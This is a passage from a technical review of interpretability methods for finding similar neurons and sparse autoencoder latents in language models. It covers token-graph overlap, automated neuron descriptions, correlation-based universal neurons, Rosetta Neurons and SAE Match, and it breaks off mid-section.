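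Garde and colleagues describe the similarity score in DeepDecipher as the "two-way maximum proportion of overlapping nodes". This seems to mean calculating the proportion for each neuron and taking the larger one, which gives P and Q a score of 100%. The two tools have authors in common, but this doesn't establish that the 60 pairs came from the same rule. One passage in *Neuron to Graph* is slight evidence that they didn't. Foote and colleagues suggest extending the comparison to find neurons whose behaviour is a subset of another neuron's, but a rule that took the larger proportion would already have found them.

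A neuron whose activating tokens are a subset of another's may be a component of that neuron rather than a duplicate. Foote and colleagues found a layer 4 neuron that responds to imports of common Python packages, and they suggest that such a neuron could combine several earlier ones, each for a single package. If so, a program that divides the overlap by the size of the smaller set would report each earlier neuron as a near-duplicate of the later one.

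The threshold is also stricter for small graphs. A neuron with ten or fewer tokens can exceed 90% only if it shares all of them, whereas one with 40 can miss three. A neuron that fires on a word wherever it appears can have no context tokens, and the proportion is undefined when neither neuron in a pair has any. Foote and colleagues don't say how they treated such pairs.

If two neurons' token lists are the same length, the percentage of tokens they share is the same whichever list it is calculated from. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, made lists of this kind by running two OPT models over Wikipedia, averaging each neuron's activation for every item in the vocabulary, and keeping the 500 items with the highest averages. They wanted to describe groups of neurons rather than match them, and they use "overlap" to mean the share of neurons that two prompts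 both activate. Their lists contain no context, and a rare token can get a high average from very few occurrences. Kervadec and colleagues warn that this makes the lists noisy and give "magikarp", the name of a Pokémon, as an example.

### Whether identical graphs mean identical neurons

The comparison uses only which tokens appear in each graph, so it can miss differences in how those tokens combine. Suppose one neuron fires on "apple" after "green" and on "pepper" after "red", and another fires on "apple" after "red" and on "pepper" after "green". The two neurons have the same activating tokens and the same context tokens, so they would score 100% on both measures, even though no phrase activates both.

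This can't have happened with the layer 1 and layer 4 neurons if their whole graphs are identical. But the drawn version of a graph omits the placeholders, which carry some information about how far apart the tokens must be. More importantly, each graph is a rough summary of its neuron. In layer 4, the average recall is 0.66, so the graphs miss about a third of the firings in the test passages, and two neurons with the same graph could differ in all of those. The average precision is 0.39, so most of the firings that a typical layer 4 graph predicts don't occur, and two neurons could differ in which ones do.

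The graphs for this pair may be much better than average, since a simple neuron is easier to summarize. Foote and colleagues don't give the scores for these graphs. They could have tested the match by using the layer 1 neuron's graph to predict when the layer 4 neuron fires on its held-out passages, and vice versa. Correlating the two neurons' activations over ordinary text would have been a stronger test, because it would have included the weaker activations.

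Neither test would show that the neurons have the same function. The graphs describe only what makes a neuron fire, and Foote and colleagues didn't compare what the paired neurons write to the residual stream or ablate any of them. The layers are numbered 0 to 5, so layers 2 to 5 can use the layer 1 neuron's output, while only layer 5 and the final prediction can use the layer 4 neuron's. Even if the two neurons fired on the same tokens and wrote in the same direction, removing one could have different consequences from removing the other.

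The search probably misses similar neurons as well. Two late neurons that both respond to software licences may have passages from different licences, so their graphs would contain different tokens. 60 is therefore a poor estimate of how many similar pairs the model has. The search is more likely to find neurons that respond to a few fixed phrases, which are most common in the early layers.

### Superposition or dropout

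Foote and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the pairs, superposition and dropout. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero at each step. If a model stores an important feature in only one neuron, it loses that feature whenever the neuron drops out, so training with dropout encourages the model to store the feature in a second neuron as well.

Under superposition, each neuron also helps represent other features. Two neurons might therefore share the feature that activates them most strongly, and so have the same top examples, but differ on the rest of the text. Superposition would then explain why the graphs match, but the neurons wouldn't be duplicates. A spare neuron produced by dropout, however, should also resemble the original in its weaker activations and write a similar direction to the residual stream, because otherwise it would be a poor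 replacement.

One could therefore compare the neurons in each pair on text that activates them only moderately. A more direct approach would be to train two models that differ only in whether training uses dropout, and count the pairs in each. An even simpler check is to find out whether the six-layer model was trained with dropout, which Foote and colleagues don't say. If it wasn't, the second explanation is ruled out.

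For a pair in different layers, both explanations may be unnecessary, because the layer 4 neuron may respond to the layer 1 neuron's output.

One reason Foote and colleagues had for identifying groups of similar neurons was that researchers could then remove them together. If a researcher ablates the neuron responsible for a model's toxic text, similar neurons elsewhere may keep the behaviour going. False matches are also a problem, because they lead the researcher to remove neurons that were doing something else.

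### How the choice of text changes a neuron's apparent meaning

Two years before these graphs, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the sentences that most activate a neuron can depend heavily on which texts researchers search. A "neuron" here is a coordinate of a layer's output in BERT. They searched several text collections for the top-activating sentences of the same neurons, and found some neurons with a clear pattern in each collection that differed between collections.

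For one neuron, the sentences that activated it most in a set of trivia questions were about song lyrics. In Wikipedia, they were about historical events or began with dates. In a collection of books, they described people taking objects out of containers. Anyone who searched only one of these collections would have found a consistent theme and had no reason to doubt it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the narrowness of common text collections, each of which covers only a small part of possible English sentences. Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activation is 3 on song lyrics, 2 on dates and 1 on containers. Song lyrics will fill the list of top examples if the collection has enough of them, and dates will fill it if the collection has no song lyrics. The neuron behaves the same way in both cases, but the list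 shows only the strongest feature that the collection contains.

This can cause both false matches and missed matches between neurons. Two neurons that share only their strongest feature will look identical in a collection where that feature is common. Two neurons that respond to the same features may look unrelated if their examples come from different collections. The second error is a risk when comparing neurons across models on Neuroscope, because Nanda took each model's examples from text like its training data. Depending on the model, that was the Pile, general web text, or a mixture of web text and Python code.

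Taking examples from the training data is sensible when studying one model, since it covers the kinds of text the model learned from. But it doesn't reveal the weaker features, whose examples fall below the top 20. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. This applies to matched pairs too, because two different neurons might have similar top examples in one dataset by coincidence, but are less likely to in four.

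### Searching for neurons by written description

Matching exact tokens doesn't link a neuron that responds to "physician" with one that responds to "surgeon", even if both are about medicine. An alternative is to have a language model describe each neuron and then search the descriptions.

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. GPT-4 first read the passages that most activated a neuron, with the activation marked beside each token, and wrote a short explanation. It then received only the explanation and a new text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

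According to a passage quoted in Willison's blog post about the paper, they grouped the neurons by converting each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and looking for clusters. The same embeddings can also be used to find a neuron's nearest neighbours, but the cosine similarity in such a search compares the explanations, not the neurons' activations or output directions.

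In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, an AI research organization, extended the method to all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much larger chat model. The model's gated neurons can have strongly negative activations, so the researchers collected separate passages for each neuron's highest and lowest values. One neuron's highest values occur on phrases such as "eastern sierra" and "east coast", and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest, which a list of top examples alone would have missed.

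They generated 25 candidate descriptions for each set of passages and kept the one that best predicted the activations on new text. This selection makes a large difference. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates from an initial version scored from 0.01, for "official documentation", to 0.86, for a list of fragments containing "ab", such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. They cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model. Foote and colleagues had built all their graphs in 48 hours on a single graphics processor, though for a model with far fewer neurons.

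Descriptions let researchers search for neurons by topic. One Llama neuron fires on passages that contain "Q-learning", "off-policy" and other terms from reinforcement learning, and its description names the field. Another neuron could have a similar description without firing on any of these tokens. Descriptions can also link neurons in models that split text into different tokens, or neurons that respond to the same subject in different languages.

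The main disadvantage of model-written descriptions is that they vary with the model that writes them. Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each neuron or latent in many models, has two descriptions for one SAE latent in GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as the word "solve" and its variations, while GPT-4o mini described it as terms related to solvents. An embedding search would place these descriptions far apart. Both words begin with "solv", and if the latent responds to that fragment, a list of its activating tokens would show it. Descriptions by newer models also differ. On another Neuronpedia page, a description by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is about technical terms followed by particular nouns, while one by o4-mini is about tokens that contain digits or punctuation.

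Descriptions written from top passages can also miss what a unit does to the output. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* gives the example of a latent in a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what a feed-forward layer does. The older method used only the passages and described the latent as a mixture of locations, political words and code. A newer method also shows the explainer which next tokens the latent makes more likely, and it produced the description "cities". Comparing descriptions of this kind is closer to comparing the directions that units write. But because the descriptions mix inputs and outputs, a reader can no longer tell from them which of these two units have in common.

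*NeuronScope* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a single description of a neuron with several functions is vague. One language model proposes broad explanations, a second breaks them into simple parts, and a third groups the parts into distinct meanings. A fourth then revises each description according to how well it fits the neuron's activations. A search could use these separate descriptions to match one function of a neuron to one function of another, much as it could compare the disconnected pieces of two token graphs.

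Researchers can search descriptions without building any of this themselves. For example, Neuronpedia's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* page, which covers a set of OpenAI models, lets users search explanations for one model or across the whole site.

The results need checking, because two neurons can behave differently even when the same description scores well for both. Choi and colleagues scored each neuron mostly on its strongest passages, and they note that some of the behaviours they want to understand depend on weaker activations. Also, a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variance in a neuron's activations, and the rest can differ between two neurons with the same description. If two neurons each have a correlation of r with the same prediction on the same text, the correlation between them can be as low as 2r² − 1, which is −0.26 for r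 = 0.61. To guarantee a correlation of at least 0.5 between the two neurons, r would have to be about 0.87.

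## Correlating every neuron in a model, from 2024

Token lists and written descriptions both come from a neuron's strongest passages, so they contain little information about its weaker activations. Correlating activations over ordinary text includes the weaker ones. Earlier studies of language models had correlated layer outputs, such as BERT's 9,984 coordinates. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues correlated feed-forward neurons instead. Even a small GPT-2 model has tens of thousands of these, and they compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in another, regardless of layer.

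### One pass over the text

The correlation formula subtracts each neuron's average from every one of its activations. A program doesn't know the averages until it has read the whole text, so it would seem to need to store all the activations first. Two GPT-2 medium models have 98,304 neurons each, and over 100 million tokens they would produce about 79 terabytes of activations at four bytes each. (Gurnee and colleagues put the figure at 36 petabytes, which doesn't fit their own counts.)

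Rearranging the formula removes the need for storage:

r(x, y) = (Σxₜyₜ − n x̄ȳ) / (√(Σxₜ² − n x̄²) × √(Σyₜ² − n ȳ²))

Here n is the number of tokens, and x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. A program can calculate the correlation from running sums that it updates as it reads. It keeps a sum of activations and a sum of squared activations for each neuron, and a sum of products for each pair of neurons. After updating these sums, it can discard the activations. For neurons A and C in the six-token example at the start, the products add up to 16 and the averages are 1 and 7/6, so the top of the fraction is 16 − 7 = 9, the same as before.

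The table of sums of products takes up nearly all the memory. For two GPT-2 medium models, it has 98,304 × 98,304 entries, or about 9.7 billion, which is 39 GB at four bytes each. That fits on one large graphics processor. A longer text doesn't make the table larger, but it takes more time to process, because every token adds one multiplication per entry. Processing 100 million tokens takes about 10¹⁸ multiplications for each pair of models. Rounding errors can build up in sums this long, so it's safer to add up each batch separately and keep the overall total at higher precision.

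### The rotated baseline

Stanford researchers had already trained five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium from different random seeds. The copies of each model share an architecture and training data. Gurnee and colleagues assumed that changing the seed is the smallest possible change to a model, so the similarity between copies should be a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect after larger changes.

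They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile. For each neuron in the first model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four results. This is close to the maximum-correlation scores of 2018, with the same weakness that the best of 98,304 candidates can score well without being a real match. They therefore repeated the search on rotated layers and subtracted the result:

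excess correlation = mean best match − mean best match among rotated neurons

They rotated a layer by replacing its neurons with the same number of random mixtures of them. The mixtures came from a matrix of random Gaussian numbers, which is only approximately a rotation. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons, B1 and B2, with equal variance, and neuron A in another model fires exactly as B1 does. A's best match is B1, with a correlation of 1. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the candidates are proportional to B1 + B2 and B1 − B2, and A has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each. In a layer of 4,096 such neurons, the typical absolute correlation with a rotated candidate would be only 1/64, because each mixture contains little of B1.

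If A's activation equals B1 + B2, the best real neuron has a correlation of only 0.71 with A, while a rotated candidate has a correlation of 1. The second model contains A's information, but not in any single neuron. Comparing real neurons with rotated ones can therefore distinguish a match between neurons from a match between layers.

Rotation also controls for problems that more text doesn't solve. The rotated layer has as many candidates as the real one, and they respond to the same tokens. If many neurons' activations change with position in the text, many of the rotated layer's mixtures of neurons will change with it too, raising the baseline along with the real score. Shuffling the tokens would remove this shared trend from the baseline, making the real matches look better than they are.

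The baseline is easier to beat for neurons that seldom fire. A mixture of thousands of neurons has a nearly bell-shaped distribution of activations, so it can't correlate closely with a neuron that is silent on most tokens and very active on a few. A high excess correlation is evidence that individual neurons match better than arbitrary directions do, but it isn't the probability that a match is genuine.

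### How many neurons have counterparts

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that this threshold was arbitrary.

| Model | Neurons | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% |

For GPT-2 medium, the paper also gives a count of 1,253 neurons, or 1.27%. Pythia is a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained for studies like this one.

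It's unclear why GPT-2 small has so many universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they may become scarcer in larger models. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small and a share of universal neurons close to GPT-2 medium's. Training text and dropout can't be the whole explanation either, since they are the same for both GPT-2 sizes.

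The threshold is also looser than you might expect from the word "universal". A neuron whose best matches have an average correlation of 0.6 can pass if its baseline is below 0.1, and at that correlation each neuron explains only 36% of the other's variance. But a neuron with a good match in one copy usually has one in all of them. Across the copies, the highest and lowest correlations for a neuron's best match differ by an average of 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for the universal ones.

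A neuron's best match in another copy of the model tends to be at a similar depth. For each layer of the first model, Gurnee and colleagues counted how many neurons had their best match in each layer of the other copies. The counts were concentrated around the corresponding layer. The method didn't force this result, because they searched every layer for matches.

### What the universal neurons respond to

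To sort the universal neurons into families, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example by whether it contains a digit. The score is the share of the neuron's variance that the label removes:

score = 1 − (average variance within the two groups) / (total variance)

If a neuron's activation is always 5 on tokens with a digit and 0 on all others, neither group has any variance and the score is 1.

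The most common family is unigram neurons, which are mostly in the first two layers and fire on one particular word or part of a word. Some of these are alphabet neurons, which fire most strongly on a single letter and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. The universal neurons include alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Other neurons respond to the previous token, for example by firing when it contains a comma, and are most common in layers 4 to 6. Position neurons, which respond to how far into the text a token is, are concentrated in layers 0 to 2.

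Syntax neurons respond to features such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and occur at all depths. Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, such as medical abstracts, places in Canada or text that isn't in English. Labels for topics are hard to generate automatically, so the tests probably missed many semantic neurons.

Many universal neurons also have near-duplicates in their own model. Several neurons may fire on the same word, and Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. But some neurons for the same word differ from each other in how they respond when the word stands alone, begins a longer word or appears inside one.

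Foote and colleagues had suggested that dropout might explain such duplicates. In these GPT-2 models, dropout acts on the output of the feed-forward part, so it never removes individual neurons during training and doesn't directly encourage duplicates. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons' weights, they found very few exact duplicates. They think it more likely that the neurons respond to the same common feature but differ on rarer ones, or that several imperfect detectors are more reliable together.

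### Activation statistics

A much smaller calculation summarizes each neuron separately. A neuron's firing rate is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero, and its mean is its average activation. Skew and kurtosis are calculated from each activation minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Skew is the average cube of these values and measures whether the distribution has a longer tail above or below the mean. Kurtosis is their average fourth power and measures how much of the variation comes from extreme values. A bell-shaped distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

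Gurnee and colleagues calculated the mean, skew and kurtosis of each neuron's input to the nonlinear function, which flattens negative values. To allow for differences between layers, they ranked each neuron against the others in its layer. Universal neurons typically had lower firing rates, lower means, and much higher skew and kurtosis. Their input was usually negative but occasionally very positive, as expected of a neuron that responds only to one specific feature. The other neurons usually had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3. Neurons that fired on most tokens were mainly in the first quarter of the model and rarely universal.

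These statistics can't show that two neurons match. Suppose neurons D and E each have an activation of 1 on 100 tokens of a 10,000-token text and 0 on the rest, but never fire on the same token.

| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on | tokens 1–100 | tokens 101–200 |
| Firing rate | 1% | 1% |
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Skew | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Kurtosis | 98 | 98 |

The two neurons match on all four statistics, but their correlation is −0.01, the lowest possible at this firing rate. One neuron might respond to French and the other to semicolons. Shuffling a neuron's activations across tokens doesn't change the four statistics, but correlation depends on which activation belongs to which token.

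The statistics are more useful for ruling out candidates. If two neurons are each either on or off, one on for a fraction p of tokens and the other for a larger fraction q, their correlation can't exceed √(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))). For firing rates of 1% and 10%, the limit is 0.30. Real activations vary in strength, so their correlation can exceed this limit. If the second neuron fires strongly on the same 1% of tokens as the first and very weakly on another 9%, the two could still correlate almost perfectly.

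Skew and kurtosis are safer filters than the mean. Two neurons with a correlation of 1 must have the same skew and kurtosis, but one can have twice the other's mean. A researcher could use loose cutoffs on skew and kurtosis to discard most candidates and correlate only the rest.

### Mutual nearest neighbours in larger models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared models across the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. The models have about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. For the largest models, a table of all neuron pairs has trillions of entries. Matching two models took from half an hour to 24 hours on eight GPUs, depending on the models' size.

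Different model families split text into different tokens, which Gurnee and colleagues had said makes them hard to compare. Dravid and colleagues kept only the token boundaries that both models share. Where one model splits a stretch of text into two tokens and the other treats it as one, they averaged each neuron's activations over the stretch. They then correlated the neurons over about 10 million tokens from the Pile.

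They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match. In the earlier example of one-to-one matching, A1's correlations were 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, and A2's were 0.85 and 0.20. A1 and B1 are each other's best match, so they form a pair. A2's best match is B1, and B2's best match is A1, so A2 and B2 both drop out. Mutual matching finds fewer pairs than one-to-one matching, but it doesn't force neurons into poor matches so that every neuron has a partner.

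Dravid and colleagues call the paired units Rosetta Neurons, a name from earlier work on image models. They fitted the number of pairs, R, to the average number of neurons in the two models, N:

R = c × N^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families. Ten times as many neurons therefore give 3 to 5 times as many pairs, and the share of neurons in pairs falls by half or more. The fits are close, with R² around 0.99, but each uses few points, and the curve for Pythia and GPT-2 has only three. Allowing a neuron's partner to be anywhere in its top few matches gave more pairs but similar exponents.

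The power law agrees only partly with the results for GPT-2. The share of universal neurons is lower in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, as the power law predicts. But their number also falls, from about 1,530 to 1,253, whereas the power law predicts an increase of 60% to 100%. The GPT-2 figures come from a threshold and different seeds, while the power law comes from mutual matching and different families, so it's hard to tell which difference matters.

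### Two controls

Mutual matching requires no minimum correlation, so even meaningless scores can produce many pairs. If every entry in an N-by-N table were an independent random number, each would have a 1/(2N − 1) chance of being the highest in both its row and its column. With N² entries, about N/2 pairs would match by chance.

Dravid and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on untrained models with random weights. They found few pairs and no consistent growth with model size, so having more candidates doesn't by itself produce the trend.

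For the other control, they used trained models but shuffled one model's activations before calculating the correlations. Each neuron kept its firing rate, mean, skew and kurtosis but lost its connection to the text. The number of pairs fell to roughly 20–100, again without a trend. This is far below N/2, presumably because a few neurons with extreme activations are, by chance, the best match for many others, and each of those few can have only one mutual partner.

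The controls rule out model size and activation statistics as the source of the pairs. They don't address shared causes of correlation, such as position in the text, because untrained models and shuffled activations largely lack those causes. A rotated baseline would have addressed them. Some Rosetta pairs could be weak matches between neurons whose activations rise and fall together only because of a shared cause.

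The text also needs to be long enough. For one pair of models with about seven billion parameters each, Dravid and colleagues varied the length from a thousand to 100 million tokens, and the set of neuron pairs became steadily more stable as the text grew. They chose 10 million tokens as a compromise between stability and computation. Image models gave similar exponents, except for DINOv3, which showed no clear trend. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because its training includes an extra constraint on its internal representations.

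### Why the matched share might shrink

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model of superposition in which features compete for neurons. Each feature has an isolation score, s, which compares the variance it contributes to its clearest neuron with the variance from everything else in that neuron. If two models isolate a feature equally well and the rest of each neuron is unrelated, the correlation between the two neurons is:

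r = s / (1 + s)

A feature that accounts for half of a neuron's variance has s = 1 and a correlation of 0.5. At s = 4, the correlation is 0.8.

They assume that a feature's importance falls with its rank k as k^(−β), where β is greater than 1, that making a feature cleaner brings diminishing returns, and that the total isolation available is proportional to the number of neurons, N. The best allocation then gives the feature at rank k an isolation of

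s(k) = (k₀ / k)^β − 1

for ranks up to k₀, and nothing beyond that. Filling the budget makes k₀ grow as N^(1/β). The number of features clean enough to match across models grows at the same rate. If β is 2, a model with four times as many neurons has twice as many matches. The observed exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2.

The exponent tests this theory only weakly, because nobody measured β separately and any β above 1 gives slower-than-proportional growth. The theory also predicts, more specifically, that matched neurons become cleaner as models grow, while the others remain mixtures.

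Evidence from language models supports this prediction. Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output direction with the direction for every token in the vocabulary and calculated the kurtosis of the cosines. Kurtosis is high when a neuron strongly affects a few next tokens and has little effect on the rest. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average kurtosis of Rosetta Neurons rose with model size, while that of other neurons stayed near the value for a normal distribution. However, this measures the selectivity of neurons' output directions, whereas the theory is about their activations.

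In larger Pythia models, the passages that most activated Rosetta Neurons also came more often from code and mathematics and less often from general prose. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of text, and a random sample of unmatched neurons showed no such shift.

### Selecting code with a single neuron

Dravid and colleagues tested how selective one matched neuron could be by using it to pick JavaScript out of a collection of functions in six programming languages. The neuron is in layer 16 of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and has a mutual partner in an OPT model. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and took the top ones until they had 16 million tokens, the size of the JavaScript portion and about 6% of the collection. They did the same with an unmatched neuron from the same layer whose most activating passages also looked like JavaScript.

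They then trained a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each selection and tested it on new JavaScript. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Training data | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Chosen by the unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Chosen by the Rosetta Neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
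| The true JavaScript functions | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The matched neuron was an almost perfect detector. The unmatched one also fired on PHP and other web code, which was not obvious from its top passages. Dravid and colleagues had chosen both neurons using only the Pile, before looking at the code collection, so they didn't tune the selection to this test.

But the experiment compares one neuron with one other in a single language, using the strongest JavaScript neuron in each group. It also doesn't test the match itself, which would require ranking the functions with the OPT partner too and checking whether that selects the same ones.

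### Similarity by depth

If best matches fall at similar depths, layers at different depths should also represent text differently. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, tested this by comparing whole layers of 24 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,048 web texts and recorded the last token's vector after every layer. At each layer, they listed the ten texts whose vectors were most similar to each text's own. Two layers are similar by this measure if their lists share many texts.

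For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model shared none of its ten neighbours with layer 10, but it shared six with layer 40 of the Gemma model. By chance, two lists would share about one text in 200.

In every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths were more similar than other layers. Depth here is relative, such as a third of the way through, because the models have different numbers of layers. Wolfram and Schein found about the same similarity at every depth, whereas Wu and colleagues had found lower layers more similar across architectures than higher ones.

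The pattern by depth also depends on the choice of text. It disappeared on random strings of letters and symbols, where early and late layers all resembled one another, apparently because they grouped strings by their last few characters. The measure gives no information about individual neurons, because two layers can group texts in the same way but divide the information differently among their neurons.

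### Comparing two layers of one model

The running sums also work when both sets of neurons come from the same model. The table is then symmetrical, and the program must skip each neuron's correlation of 1 with itself. For two layers of GPT-2 medium, the table has 4,096 × 4,096 entries and takes only 67 MB.

The depth results suggest starting with nearby layers. If layers 3 and 20 contained much the same neurons, matches from another copy of the model would be scattered over both. Gurnee and colleagues propose comparing only adjacent layers in larger models. In a model with 24 layers, comparing each layer with itself and its neighbours covers 70 of the 576 combinations, or 12%. This shortcut will miss some pairs, because the results only show where a neuron's best match lies, and a slightly worse one may exist ten layers away.

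The finding that 1.23% of neurons have counterparts in other training runs doesn't imply that the same share have counterparts in another layer. Many features are needed only once in a model, so a neuron that appears in every training run may have no similar neuron elsewhere in the same model. Conversely, two layers of one model may contain similar neurons that appear in no other training run.

A high correlation between neurons in the same model is also harder to interpret, because the earlier neuron may make the later one fire. Rotating the later layer would show whether the match depends on that particular neuron, but not whether one neuron makes the other fire.

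This problem doesn't arise for neurons in the same layer. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, studied the last feed-forward layer of Pythia and other models. They fixed each neuron's activation at its average to find the neurons with the largest effect on predictions of rare words. They then correlated the activations of these neurons and clustered them using the distance 1 − |r|. They report that these neurons tend to fire with one another and not with the rest of the layer. Since the neurons were chosen for their effect on the same kind of word, some of that correlation may come from a shared trigger.

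Mutual matching is a poor way to find every neuron that resembles a given one. If layer 1 has five neurons for the word "on" and layer 2 has one, at most one of the five can be its mutual match, and the other four will appear to have no counterpart. A list of all correlations above the rotated baseline, sorted from highest to lowest, would include all five.

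## Matching sparse autoencoder features from layer to layer, from 2024

Correlating every pair of neurons takes a lot of computation, and correlating every pair of SAE latents takes even more. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, while the SAEs that Balcells and colleagues used for its residual stream have 24,576 latents in each of 12 layers, or about 295,000 in total. Having eight times as many units means there are 64 times as many pairs to correlate.

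In 2024, researchers began matching latents in different layers by their decoder directions instead, which doesn't require running the model on any text.

### Why directions in different layers are comparable

Suppose the residual stream after layer 5 of a model contains the direction d whenever the text is about medicine. If layer 6 adds little along d, the SAEs for the two layers should each learn a latent whose decoder direction is roughly d. These might be latent 300 in one SAE and latent 9,112 in the other, but the cosine between their decoder directions will be close to 1.

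A cosine that high is very unlikely to arise by chance. The residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 2B, which many of these studies use, has 2,304 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, and the best match among 16,384 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.09. Learned directions aren't random, so chance matches between them probably have somewhat higher cosines.

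The comparison requires both SAEs to use the same coordinates, which isn't always the case even within one model. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, has attention SAEs that take vectors of 2,048 numbers as input, before the model converts them to the 2,304 of the residual stream. The cosine between a feature from one of these SAEs and a feature from a residual stream SAE is therefore undefined.

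Comparing decoder directions by cosine similarity can also fail when the coordinates match. If a later layer reads a feature from one direction and writes it in another, the cosine similarity will be low even though the feature is the same. Two latents with nearly the same decoder direction may also fire on different tokens.

### SAE Match

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) starts from the idea that the SAEs of two layers might contain similar latents in a different order. Its method, SAE Match, reorders one set of latents to bring it as close as possible to the other. Li and colleagues had used the same one-to-one matching for image filters, but SAE Match uses distances between weights instead of correlations between activations.

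Let dᵢ be the decoder direction of latent i in the earlier layer, and let π(i) be its partner in the later one. SAE Match chooses the pairing π that minimizes the total squared distance:

Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − d′_π(i)‖²

The squared distance between two directions expands to:

‖dᵢ − d′ⱼ‖² = ‖dᵢ‖² + ‖d′ⱼ‖² − 2 dᵢ · d′ⱼ

Every one-to-one pairing uses each latent exactly once, so the sum of the squared lengths is the same for all pairings. Minimizing the distance is therefore the same as maximizing the sum of the dot products. Finding the pairing that does this is called the linear assignment problem. For two SAEs with 16,384 latents each, the table of dot products has about 268 million entries. If every direction has length 1, the dot products are cosines.

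The same calculation works for encoder directions. In most of their experiments, Balagansky and colleagues matched latents using encoder weights, decoder weights and biases together.

### Folding the thresholds into the weights

The Gemma Scope SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function, which has a learned threshold θ for each latent. A latent's activation equals its encoder output if that output is above θ, and is zero otherwise.

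The vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth. Balagansky and colleagues found that the average threshold grows with them, while the decoder directions stay about the same length. The thresholds therefore contain information about scale that a comparison of decoder directions leaves out. To include it, they "fold" each latent's threshold into its weights:

w_enc′ = w_enc / θ

b_enc′ = b_enc / θ

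w_dec′ = θ × w_dec

θ′ = 1

Folding doesn't change what the SAE computes. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 2 and its encoder outputs 6. Before folding, the latent adds 6 × w_dec to the SAE's output. After folding, the encoder outputs 3, which is above the new threshold of 1, and the latent adds 3 × 2w_dec, which is the same vector. The folded decoder vector is what the latent adds when its encoder output is barely above the threshold.

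Folding can change which latents match. Suppose latent X has a threshold of 2 and two candidate matches in the next layer, Y and Z. All three decoder directions have length 1.

| Candidate | Threshold | Cosine with X | Squared distance before folding | Squared distance after folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 3 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Z | 2 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Before folding, the squared distance from X is 2 − 2 × cosine, so Y is closer. After folding, the vectors for X and Z have length 2 and the vector for Y has length 3. The squared distance from X to Y is then 4 + 9 − 2 × 2 × 3 × 0.90 = 2.2. From X to Z it is 4 + 4 − 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.85 = 1.2, so Z is closer despite its lower cosine.

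In a full one-to-one matching, X's partner also depends on the other latents, because the matching minimizes the total distance over all pairs. Suppose the earlier layer has a second latent, W, with a threshold of 3 and a cosine of 0.8 with both Y and Z. Before folding, the total is 0.6 if X is paired with Y and W with Z, and 0.7 if X is paired with Z and W with Y. After folding, these totals become 5.6 and 4.8, so X switches to Z. If W's cosines were both 0.6 instead, the totals after folding would be 8.0 and 8.4, and X would stay with Y.

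### Composing matches over several layers

Suppose that latent 5 in layer 10 matches latent 812 in layer 11, which matches latent 40 in layer 12. Following the chain gives a match between layer 10 and layer 12 without comparing those layers directly. In matrix form, where each P is a table of zeros and ones that records one pairing:

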